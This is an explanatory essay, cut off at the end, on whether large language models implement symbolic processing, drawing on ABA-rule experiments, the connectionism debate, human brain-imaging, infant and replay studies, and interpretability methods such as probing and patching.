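# Whether large language models implement symbolic processing that human brains perform only when engaged in tasks

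## What does it mean for a brain or a network to process symbols?

Symbolic processing is the manipulation of discrete units by rules that depend on a unit's position or type, regardless of what the unit stands for. People do this in long division and formal logic. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, can do both too, although no programmer wrote the rules into them. Developers train LLMs to predict the next piece of a text, and the models contain only lists of numbers. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether those numbers ever work as symbols, and they have had a similar disagreement about the brain since at least the 1980s. Both disagreements bear on the claim that LLMs implement a kind of symbolic processing that human brains perform only when engaged in tasks.

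In the sequence "dog cup dog, pen hat", the missing last word is "pen", because the third item of each triple repeats the first. Psychologists call this the ABA rule. Under the ABB rule, the third item repeats the second, so "dog cup cup, pen hat" continues with "hat". Psychologists have tested infants on such patterns. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, an LLM whose internals are open to inspection. Each problem consisted of two complete triples and an unfinished third, made of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts) drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The model completed 95% of the problems correctly.

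The puzzle is informative because its words are drawn at random. A system that had learned only which words tend to go together would have no basis for choosing an answer, since no fact about pens and hats favours one over the other. To answer reliably, the system has to register that two items in the example are the same and then apply that relation to different words. Yang and colleagues take reliable success as a strong hint of some form of symbol processing. It is not proof, for reasons that require a few definitions.

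### Following a rule, or only seeming to

In the ABA rule, the letters A and B are variables, which are symbols that can take different values while the rule stays the same. In the first triple A has the value "dog", and in the second it has the value "pen". Binding links a value to a variable, or an element to its place in a structure. For structures such as sentences, researchers usually speak of roles and fillers. A role is a position, such as "subject", and a filler is whatever occupies it, so in "cats chase dogs" the filler "cats" has the role of subject. A rule is an instruction stated in terms of variables or roles, such as "repeat A", rather than particular words, so it also applies to words nobody has tried it on.

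A system can produce the right answers without processing symbols. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. In one condition, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A (say, "dog" and "pen") and the other half only as B (say, "cup" and "hat"). A network can then solve every training problem without checking whether any two words are the same. If the example ends in an A-word, it can copy the first word of the query, and if the example ends in a B-word, it can copy the second.

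These networks scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then replaced the average internal activity for "this item is an A" with the activity for "this item is a B" at the end of the example. If a network's answer depends on a representation of the variable, this swap should turn an ABA answer into an ABB answer. It did so 98% of the time in networks trained on tokens that could play either role, and almost never in networks trained on tokens with fixed roles. Li and Webb also reversed the roles at test time. On "cup dog cup, hat pen", the shortcut gives the wrong answer, "pen". After training with fixed roles, networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed this test, but those with larger vocabularies passed, which suggests that a network does not always take an available shortcut.

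Saying that a network follows the ABA rule can mean that its answers agree with the rule on the problems tested. It can also mean that the network runs a procedure in which some internal state plays the role of A, and that changing this state changes the answer as the rule requires. Only the second should be called symbol processing, and test scores alone cannot establish that a network does it.

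### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

LLMs process symbols in the trivial sense that they take in and produce words. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that LLMs owe much of their success to natural language, a symbolic system that packs information tightly enough to make general inference tractable. But that argument concerns the models' inputs and outputs, and the computation between them is numerical.

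The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it has learned to associate with that token. It must then combine these vectors in a way that preserves word order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a toy example in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. Adding the two to represent "dogs jump" gives [2.6, 1.5], but addition ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" would therefore get the same vector as "dogs chase cats", as would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network can record which element fills which role when it can only combine numbers.

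Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which move information between positions in a text. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which initially represents the token and its position. Every layer of the network reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer has two kinds of component.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query and a key, which together determine where the head takes information from, and a value, which determines what information it takes. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the products. Positions with better matches get more weight in an average of the values, which the head adds to the residual stream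 at the current position.

Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. They pass the vector at that position through a large set of simple units and add the result back to the vector, so they can transform information that attention has moved there but cannot bring in information from other positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

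Yang and colleagues describe how attention could produce a variable out of these parts. Consider a head at the third item of "dog cup dog". Its query and keys represent the words, so the query for the second "dog" matches the key of the first. Its values, however, carry only an item's position within the triple. The third item therefore receives a vector that means, in effect, "same as item one", and the vector would be identical for "lamp key lamp". This vector is a candidate for A because it depends on the relation between the words rather than on which words they are. Later heads would still have to determine that another A comes next, and then find the word that A stands for in the unfinished triple. Yang and colleagues compare this last step to dereferencing in a computer, where a program follows a pointer to a location in memory and fetches what is stored there.

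Many transformers contain induction heads, which are simpler than the mechanism the puzzle requires. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. This helps a model repeat a name that has already appeared in a document, but in "dog cup dog, pen hat" the head has nothing to copy because "hat" has not occurred before.

Nobody assigns these jobs to heads. Developers train the network by having it predict the next token in a stretch of text, comparing its prediction with the actual token, and slightly adjusting its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. One by-product is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task, such as the ABA puzzle, from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural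 networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention resembles the memory addressing of symbolic computers, because information at one place in a sequence can direct the network to another. This resemblance makes symbol processing possible in a transformer, but it does not show whether training produces it.

### The debate from Newell and Simon to Marcus

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system consists of physical patterns that can combine into larger expressions, plus processes that operate on those expressions. They held that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that a machine of this type could be intelligent, and "necessary" meant that anything intelligent, including the brain, would be one.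 Programs in this tradition applied if-then rules to structured expressions. Lampinen (2026) explains in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that these programs were hard to generalise because they had no good way to pick out the few inferences that mattered from the huge number they could make about any action.

Connectionists replied in 1986 with the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes, by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators. A connectionist model is a network of simple units whose knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between them. The best-known example in the volumes was a model of the English past tense. Young children say "went", later go through a phase of saying "goed" or "wented", and then return to "went". On a symbolic account, the child has learned the rule "add -ed", which for a time overrides the stored exception.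 The network has no separate rule and uses the same connections for regular and irregular verbs. As the child learns many more regular verbs, the connections that once produced "went" no longer do so until further practice adjusts them. *Parallel Distributed Processing* also suggested that people do much of their formal reasoning with external symbols such as written equations.

Two years later Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published the most influential attack on this programme, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. It begins by comparing knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this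 property systematicity, and they argue that thought has it too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The natural explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If so, mental representations have internal structure, and mental processes respond to that structure. Connectionist models of the time did not require this, so in Fodor and Pylyshyn's view they could at most describe the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

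Fodor and Pylyshyn chose the systematicity argument because it does not require that people can, in principle, understand infinitely many sentences. An older argument relied on that claim, which connectionists did not accept. Rumelhart and McClelland had noted how badly people cope with nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other nested sentences are easy, such as the one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat.

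Connectionists questioned the premise instead. According to Lampinen, adults who are taught something new may give answers that agree with the systematic generalisation only 70–90% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues add that specialised networks turned out to be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed. These replies weaken the argument but do not quite refute it. People may make mistakes with a new rule and still have a rule, and no one has yet found a speaker who can say only one of the two sentences about John and the girl.

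Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist, shifted the argument from structure to variables. A person told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", infers "frum", even though neither word means anything. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) describes such inferences as universals because they hold for any item, just as any name that can be the subject of a sentence can also be its object. On one account, people can extend them to unfamiliar items because the mind has mechanisms that manipulate variables. Marcus argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that human-like abstraction requires such mechanisms. Later experiments gave some support to his concern about networks. McCoy and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. The ABA puzzle raises the same issue because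 it also requires generalising to arbitrary items.

### Four positions

Networks of a kind that Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus thought inadequate now write software and prove theorems. The dispute continues because it was never only about what networks could do.

Eliminativism holds that networks make symbols unnecessary. On this view, symbolic theories give a rough sketch of behaviour that is "occasionally useful but often misleading", as McClelland puts it (quoted by McCoy and colleagues), and the real explanation lies in the network. Lampinen defends a view close to this one. He argues that people learn classical symbol manipulation with effort and never fully master it. In one of his studies, participants worked through examples of a simple algebraic structure and then performed near chance on questions about its formal rules. He also cites Google DeepMind's 2024 system for olympiad mathematics,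 which reasoned inside a formal language and reached silver-medal level, and a 2025 system that reasoned in ordinary prose and reached gold. The comparison between these systems is a good argument against building symbolic constraints into a system from outside, but a weaker argument about what happens inside the network, which might have developed variables of its own.

Implementationalism, the position of Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus, holds that a network can match the abilities of a symbol system only by containing one. On this view, the network runs a symbolic program roughly as a chip runs software. A network that generalises as systematically as a symbol system but has no symbolic structure inside would refute this view. The success of LLMs does not refute it, though many people think it does.

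Limitivism, the name McCoy and colleagues use for a proposal in Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), lies between the two. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice only approximate them. Smolensky compared this to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics, where classical mechanics describes large objects very well but not exactly. He illustrated it with a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answers correctly, as though it had Ohm's law stored as a rule. Under less ideal conditions it can violate Ohm's law, because it actually contains many soft constraints that together usually produce behaviour consistent with the law. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism for today's LLMs because symbolic structures reproduce the models'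 internal vectors closely but not perfectly.

Smolensky's paper also contains an early idea similar to the claim that brains process symbols only during certain tasks. He distinguished a "conscious rule interpreter", which people use when they follow taught instructions step by step, from an "intuitive processor", which handles perception, fluent speech and most skilled performance. Both run on the same network. A symbolic description fits the rule interpreter well but the intuitive processor only roughly. With practice, a task passes from the rule interpreter to the intuitive processor.

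Griffiths and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level), the steps and representations it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical medium in which it does so (the implementation level). One can explain a bird's flight by aerodynamics or by feathers and muscles, and the explanations do not compete. Griffiths and colleagues propose that logic and grammar belong at the computational level, where they describe the problems that minds and LLMs have to solve, while networks describe how both approximate the solutions. Networks now produce behaviour that once seemed to show symbols at the algorithmic level, so that behaviour is no longer evidence for them. The researchers do not rule out symbols at that level, but they ask for new evidence. Their position therefore conflicts less with limitivism than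 it first appears to, and McCoy is an author of both papers.

The positions differ on the ABA puzzle. An eliminativist would expect to find no internal state that functions as A for all words alike. An implementationalist would expect such a state in any network that has truly mastered the rule, and a limitivist would expect one that works for most words but is less distinct for others. For Griffiths and colleagues, the ABA rule explains why "pen" is the correct answer whatever the mechanism. Experiments on a network's internals can provide evidence about these differences.

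### Three questions in one claim

The claim that LLMs implement symbolic processing that brains perform only when engaged in tasks makes an assumption about brains and conflates three questions about models. The most basic question is whether LLMs process symbols at all, meaning that they run a procedure over variables rather than merely give the answers such a procedure would produce.

Even if language models process symbols, they did not necessarily learn to do so from human text, which is full of people's written division, proofs and programs. Li and Webb's networks developed internal variables from sequences of arbitrary tokens, without any human-written text.

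Another question is whether models process symbols only when a task calls for it. An LLM might bind words like "cats" to roles like subject in every sentence it processes, even when the prompt sets no problem, or it might form variables only when a puzzle like "dog cup dog, pen hat" requires them.

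## Do human brains process symbols only when engaged in a task?

The claim that brains process symbols only when engaged in a task could mean, narrowly, that people deliberately follow explicit rules, as in long division, only while working on a task. More broadly, it could mean that nothing resembling symbol processing happens in the brain at any other time.

The narrow reading is close to true by definition, because deliberately applying a rule is itself a task. A person lying idle in a brain scanner who starts adding up a shopping bill has begun a task, even if no experimenter asked for one. The broad reading could more easily be wrong, because it concerns what brains do while people listen, rest or let their minds wander.

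By "task", neuroscientists usually mean an instruction with a goal, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. "Rest" means a period without such instructions. Most of what they know about how the brain handles explicit rules comes from tasks in this sense.

### Which brain areas work on logic problems

The brain's language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, typically in the left hemisphere. According to *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024), it responds reliably when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, listen to music or work out what a computer program does. Arithmetic and computer code instead engage the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas in both hemispheres that become more active during many effortful, goal-directed tasks.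 Damage to this network tends to lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, examined which brain areas support logic. They scanned 29 adults with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They first located each participant's language network by comparing brain activity when the participant read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. They also located the multiple demand network by comparing activity when the participant remembered the positions of eight squares in a grid with activity when they remembered four.

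Subsets of the participants then did three reasoning tasks. In the induction task, they saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule, which might be to add 2 to every number, remove repeats or rotate the list by three places. Each rule can be written as a short computer program. Participants had eight problems in which to find a rule. The experimenters then showed them the correct rule and asked them to apply it to two more lists. Comparing the two phases separates searching for a rule from applying it.

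The second task used syllogisms. An easy one stated that a block cannot be yellow if it is large and that the block is large, then concluded that it is not yellow. A hard one used the same conditional but stated that the block is yellow, and participants had to judge whether this means it cannot be large. Reasoning backwards made people slower and less accurate. In the third task, matrix reasoning, participants saw four geometric patterns and picked the one that did not fit. The easy version required only spotting a different shape.

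| Comparison | Participants | Language network | Multiple demand network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule minus applying it | 17 | Small increase (0.26) | Clear increase |
| Hard minus easy syllogisms | 23 | No reliable difference (−0.04) | No reliable difference |
| Hard minus easy matrix problems | 17 | No reliable difference (0.15) | Clear increase |

The numbers give the change in the fMRI signal. For comparison, sentences raised the language network's response by 1.55 over made-up words. The small effect of induction was statistically reliable, but when participants were searching for a rule, their language areas still responded no more than they did to made-up words.

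The language network responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms, since people have to read them, but the response did not grow with the difficulty of the deduction. Half of the syllogisms contained made-up words ("If the tep is ag..."), and these produced as much activity as the ones about blocks, although made-up words normally weaken the response to a sentence. Kean and colleagues speculate that participants treated both real and made-up words as variables, extracted the relations between them and passed those relations on to another system.

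That other system consisted of several frontal and parietal areas outside the multiple demand network. A search of the whole brain found that these areas responded more to the hard syllogisms. Finding a rule for number lists and drawing a conclusion from a conditional both look like clear examples of symbol manipulation, but they engaged different areas, so rule-based reasoning does not depend on a single part of the brain.

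### Two people who lost most of their grammar

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task but not whether the task depends on them, so Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, had large lesions in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. They had marked difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could have splashed the other and only the grammar shows which one did.

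S.A. and G.S. did the induction task on paper. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from a group of 40 people without brain damage. On a standard matrix reasoning test they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages. G.S. could also sketch some of the rules he had found, including one that reversed the list.

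Two patients are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason about abstract rules without working grammar. Other studies have found that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on some reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues attribute this to anatomy, since a stroke that destroys language areas often also damages nearby areas. The patients could not attempt the syllogisms, which are verbal, so the evidence from aphasia covers induction and matrix problems but not pure deduction. It also comes from adults who had language for decades before losing it, and language may have helped them learn to reason as children.

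These results modestly support the narrow reading. When people work with explicit rules, they use brain areas outside the language network, some of which become active during almost any demanding task.

### Why comparing two tasks cannot reveal what happens at rest

The experiments cannot show that this machinery is idle when people have not been given a problem, because each comparison subtracts one task from another.

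Suppose a brain area's activity is 5 units while someone searches for a rule and 3 units while they apply one. The difference is 2, whether the area's activity at rest is 0, 1 or 3. The subtraction also removes activity from anything that searching and applying have in common, such as holding a rule in mind and binding numbers to positions in a list. Comparing hard syllogisms with easy ones likewise removes the activity they share, since both require a deduction.

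Comparing a task with rest would provide only limited evidence. fMRI has no absolute zero, so researchers measure activity relative to a baseline, often a period in which participants look at a blank screen or a cross. An area that is more active during logic problems may still be doing something similar at a lower rate during the baseline. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (2022) describes the resting brain as "nevertheless not quiet", and points out that researchers long knew little about the content of its activity. fMRI is also slow. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a brief involvement of the language areas in reasoning, and it could also miss brief bursts of symbol-like activity at rest.

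To test the broad reading, researchers have to look for traces of abstract structure in people who have no instructions to follow. Psychologists have tried this with babies and resting adults.

### Infants and the ABA rule

Seven-month-olds cannot take instructions, so if they learn an abstract pattern just by hearing speech, they do so without a task in the experimenter's sense. *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus et al., 1999) reported that they can learn such patterns. Each baby heard two minutes of three-syllable strings with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li" for ABA. The researchers then played strings made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light, and timed how long the baby looked towards it. Babies looked for 9.0 seconds on average when the string broke the familiar pattern and 6.3 seconds when it kept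 to it. Fifteen of the 16 babies showed this preference.

Two further experiments, with 16 babies each, tested simpler explanations. In one, the researchers chose syllables so that babies could not rely on learned sequences of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. In the other, they compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a syllable twice in a row, because babies could have told ABB from ABA by that repetition alone. The preference remained in both experiments. A simple neural network of the time could not distinguish the patterns, because it learned about each word separately and had learned nothing about the new ones. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants have a mechanism that manipulates variables, alongside one that tracks which sounds tend to follow each other.

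The finding entered textbooks, but it has not held up well. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an overall effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, while the original effects had ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. Results also varied widely across studies, and there were signs that failed experiments had gone unpublished.

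In *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) then repeated one of the original experiments, using the original recordings with 96 Dutch seven-month-olds. The babies looked for an average of 6.60 seconds while hearing strings that broke the pattern and 6.52 seconds while hearing strings that followed it. The syllables were English, and may have been so new to the Dutch babies that they attended to the sounds and missed the pattern.

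*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, made that explanation less plausible. It used syllables that babies from many language backgrounds should be able to tell apart. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old, and 650 of them entered the main analysis. The infants showed no sign of rule learning, and the data were about 30 times more likely if the effect was absent than if it was present. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking time made no difference. Only one of 31 samples showed an effect, about what chance would produce. A separate analysis of the 19 seven-month-olds from English-speaking homes tested with the original procedure also found no effect.

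A null result for looking times does not prove that babies fail to learn the rule. In some earlier studies, infants preferred the familiar pattern to the new one, and if both preferences occur in one sample, they can cancel out. Members of the same consortium are now trying measures of pupil size and blood flow in the brain. Visser and colleagues also cite older evidence that newborns respond differently to ABB strings and strings of three different syllables. But the newborns did not distinguish ABA strings from strings of three different syllables, so they may have been detecting only immediate repetition, which does not require variables.

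Even a reliable effect would not have shown what mechanism produced it. Soon after the original paper, several groups built neural networks that reproduced the babies' behaviour without built-in symbols. Looking times are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and test scores for language models have the same limitation. The infant study was once the best-known evidence that people process variables without a task, but it is currently too weak to support that claim. Its failure removes an argument against the broad reading but is not evidence for it.

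### Replay of learned structure during rest

Evidence from resting adults is more direct, because it comes from the brain itself. In rats, certain cells in the hippocampus fire when the rat is at a particular place in a maze. When the rat later pauses or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same order, but many times faster. This is called replay. If replay only repeated what had happened, it would be mere memory. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) tested whether human replay instead follows a rule that a person has learned.

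On the first day, participants learned how to unscramble a series of eight pictures into two sequences of four. The rule assigned each picture a place according to when it appeared, so the first picture shown might belong second in the first sequence. On the second day, participants saw eight new pictures, scrambled in the same way, and had to work out the correct sequences. They then rested for five minutes.

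During the rest period, the researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields the brain produces and can follow changes over thousandths of a second. They had already trained a program to recognise the brain's response to each picture, and they now searched the resting data for faint recurrences of those responses and checked whether they tended to occur in a particular order. The responses recurred about 40 milliseconds apart, in the order given by the rule rather than the order in which participants had seen the pictures. In the second of two experiments, no picture had been shown immediately before the one that followed it in the correct sequence, so simple association between successive pictures could not explain the result.

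In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also trained programs to recognise a picture's position in its sequence, whichever picture it was. During rest, the pattern for a position appeared about 50 milliseconds before the pattern for the picture that belonged there, which looks like a role followed by its filler. The position patterns also recurred in reverse order during a rest period on the second day, before participants had seen any of the new pictures. At that point, a position resembles a variable that has not yet been assigned a value.

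These signals are weak. The program identified the right position 33% of the time, whereas guessing among four would give 25%. Participants with stronger replay did not perform better, perhaps because almost everyone learned the sequences. The rest period was also not entirely free of the task, since participants had just finished learning and knew the experiment would continue. Some may have rehearsed the sequences on purpose, although 40 milliseconds per picture is much too fast for deliberate rehearsal.

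Later work has found similar replay. In *Reduced coupling between offline neural replay events and default mode network activation* (2023), participants again had to infer sequences, then rested for five minutes. The researchers tested whether replay coincided with activity in the default mode network, a set of areas more active when people are not occupied with the outside world. The coupling was weaker in people with schizophrenia than in healthy participants.

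The method has since come into question. In *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026) taught participants associations among ten pictures, recorded eight minutes of rest afterwards, and found no replay. To test whether they could have detected it, they inserted artificial replay events into recordings made before participants had seen any pictures. The standard analysis detected these events only at rates above 80 a minute. Recordings from electrodes inside the human brain suggest that the hippocampal bursts associated with replay occur about 1.5 to 4 times a minute during rest.

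Kern and colleagues therefore do not take their null result as proof that replay was absent. But the same numbers make it harder to explain the studies that did report replay. If the method needs more than one replay event per second, studies with about 20 participants should rarely detect replay at realistic rates. Either the cortex replays sequences much more often than hippocampal recordings suggest, which is possible, or some of the reported sequences are artefacts. Kern and colleagues saw fluctuations that looked like weak replay even in recordings made before participants had seen any pictures. They do not know the cause but suspect that ordinary brain rhythms contribute.

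Liu and colleagues had some protection against this problem because they found no replay of the order participants had actually seen, and no replay of the pictures before participants had seen them. A general artefact should have produced apparent replay in both cases. Electrodes implanted in a few patients have also recorded replay directly in the motor cortex during rest and sleep, but that replay repeated experienced sequences rather than applying a rule to new items. Replay is still the best evidence from brain recordings against the broad reading, though it needs confirmation with a more sensitive method.

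### Mental programs and pointers

Neither the scans nor the replay studies explain how neurons could carry out operations on variables. Two theoretical proposals offer possible explanations, and they have different implications for what happens when people aren't engaged in a task.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose in *Symbols and mental programs* (2022) that humans have several internal languages of thought, for domains such as geometry, music and number. Each language has a small set of basic symbols, which the brain combines into short programs that describe repetition with variation. In a language for shapes, a square might be "draw a line, turn a right angle, and do this four times". An irregular four-sided figure needs a longer program because each side and angle requires its own instruction. The theory predicts that patterns with shorter programs are easier for people to perceive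 and remember.

Experiments by Dehaene's group fit this prediction. When people have to find the odd one out among several four-sided shapes, they do better with squares and rectangles than with irregular figures. French preschoolers and adults in Namibia with little formal schooling show this pattern, but baboons trained on the same task do not. Dehaene and colleagues take this as a sign that the capacity is innate and specific to humans, contrary to the view that people acquire symbol manipulation only through effort and instruction. The languages of thought they propose do not depend on the brain's language areas, which agrees with the results from aphasia. Kean and colleagues consider a related idea, that thoughts are symbolic programs that can also handle probabilities, perhaps the most promising symbolic account of logical reasoning. However, their data do not test it against rivals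 such as mental imagery.

If Dehaene and colleagues are right, a person compresses the pattern of a tiled floor into a small program just by looking at it, so the broad reading is false. But their evidence comes mostly from people looking for an odd shape or listening for a wrong note, so it supports the existence of mental programs better than the idea that they run all the time. A short program may also describe which patterns people find easy even if the brain doesn't run that program.

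In *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, Trenton Kriete and colleagues (2013) built a simulated neural network based on two parts of the brain that support working memory. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds information for short periods. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside the brain, act as gates that control when information enters this store and when it can influence the rest of the brain. The network learns by trial and error when to open the gates.

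The network took in a sentence as a set of words and roles, then reported which word had filled a given role. Kriete and colleagues had one group of simulated cells hold the word, while another group, assigned to the role, held only the location of the first. When asked for the subject, the network looks up the location, opens the corresponding gate and reads out the word stored there. Computer scientists call this indirection, and the stored location is a pointer, as in Yang and colleagues' account of the ABA puzzle. Because the role's cells never have to represent the word itself, the network could handle words in roles where it had not encountered them before. A more straightforward design, which stored the word "cats" in a place reserved for the subject, would have to learn separately how to handle each word in each role.

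The simulation by Kriete and colleagues shows that brain-like parts can bind variables without a built-in symbolic program. Nobody has recorded such pointers in a human prefrontal cortex. The simulated network also made errors, which Kriete and colleagues count in its favour because people make errors with new combinations too. The gates open when opening them has led to success before, which fits the idea that binding serves a goal. But the design does not limit that goal to a problem set by somebody else, and the example Kriete and colleagues chose was understanding sentences.

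### Ordinary sentences and the limits of "task"

Understanding speech may be the most common case of binding. To understand "The diver splashed the dolphin", a listener has to register which role the diver fills and which the dolphin fills. S.A. and G.S. could no longer do this reliably, although they could still find rules for lists of numbers. Most people track these roles whenever they overhear a conversation, without being told to and without trying. The language network responds to natural stories as well as to sentences in controlled experiments, and researchers who compare language models with brain recordings mostly study this kind of comprehension.

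A defender of the broad reading could respond in two ways. The first is to deny that the brain uses symbols to understand sentences. It might record who did what to whom in a form that only approximates roles and fillers, as Smolensky proposed for his intuitive processor. Brain imaging has not settled this. The response also weakens the original claim, because the brain may likewise only approximate symbols when it solves a syllogism. The second is to count listening as a task. But then looking at a tiled floor is also a task, and the brain is engaged in a task during nearly all waking activity.

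Only the narrow reading is therefore tenable, which is that people work through explicit rules step by step when they have a reason to, whether their own or one given to them. There is no good evidence that the brain stops using variables, roles or structured sequences at other times, and the findings on sentences and replay give some reason to think that it continues to use them.

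## What would show that a network's activations carry out a symbolic procedure?

Researchers studying replay had to infer what the brain was doing from faint magnetic signals. With a language model whose internals are open, researchers can record all the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input), change any of them, and rerun the prompt. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that neuroscientists can only imagine having such access to a brain, and that the access would not amount to an explanation. A full recording of Llama3-70B completing "dog cup dog, pen hat" is a very long list of numbers, and researchers still have to show that some of them work as the variable A.

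Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The weaker methods below test only the first condition.

### Reading information out of activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for the variable A, they could record the vector at the third word of many triples, label each vector "A" or "B", train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds on triples made of new words, the vectors contain information about which variable the third word stands for.

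A powerful probe can mislead because it may compute the answer itself. Suppose the vector contains the three words of the triple but nothing about how they are related. A probe with several layers could compare the words and detect that the third repeats the first, although the network never made that comparison. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers argued for years about how complex a probe should be, without reaching agreement. Some kept their probes simple, and others measured how much a probe could memorise.

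Even a very simple probe can find information that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is given one extra artificial neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as it did before, but a probe would still read gender from the neuron perfectly.

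Representational similarity analysis does without a classifier. Researchers measure how similar the network's vectors are for different prompts, and compare the result with the pattern that a hypothesis predicts. Yang and colleagues built sets of four prompts for this purpose, which look like this when shortened to one complete triple:

| Prompt | Variable that comes next | Word that comes next |
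|---|---|---|
| dog cup dog, pen hat | A | pen |
| dog cup dog, hat pen | A | hat |
| cup dog dog, hat pen | B | pen |
| cup dog dog, pen hat | B | hat |

If the vector at the end of the prompt encodes the variable, the two ABA prompts should give similar vectors, and so should the two ABB prompts. If it encodes the next word, the prompts that continue with "pen" should give similar vectors instead. In this example, prompts with the same rule also share their first triple, so a fair test must compare prompts made of different words. Yang and colleagues used 40 sets of words.

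The analysis can reveal when a vector reflects mostly the variable and partly the word. Like a probe, however, it cannot show that the network uses what it encodes. Researchers have to interfere with the network to show that.

### Patching, worked through on one example

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, describes the basic procedure, called patching. Researchers run the model on one prompt and store the activation of a chosen component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on another prompt, but replace the component's activation with the stored value. If the output changes, the component's activation affects it.

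A good choice of prompts makes the change informative. For example, the prompt that receives the activation could be "dog cup dog, pen hat", which follows the ABA rule, and the donor could be "cup dog dog, hat pen", which follows the ABB rule. In both prompts, the complete triple ends in "dog" and the correct continuation is "pen", but the final "dog" stands for A in the receiving prompt and for B in the donor.

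Suppose a head writes the variable into the residual stream at that final "dog", and researchers copy the head's output from the donor into the receiving prompt. The words stay the same, but the network now has a B where it had an A. If later steps work on the variable, they should retrieve the B of "pen hat" and output "hat". Neither prompt has "hat" as its correct answer, so a patch that merely carried over the donor's answer would leave the output at "pen".

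To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues use a causal mediation score. It relies on logits, the token scores that a model converts into probabilities. For this example:

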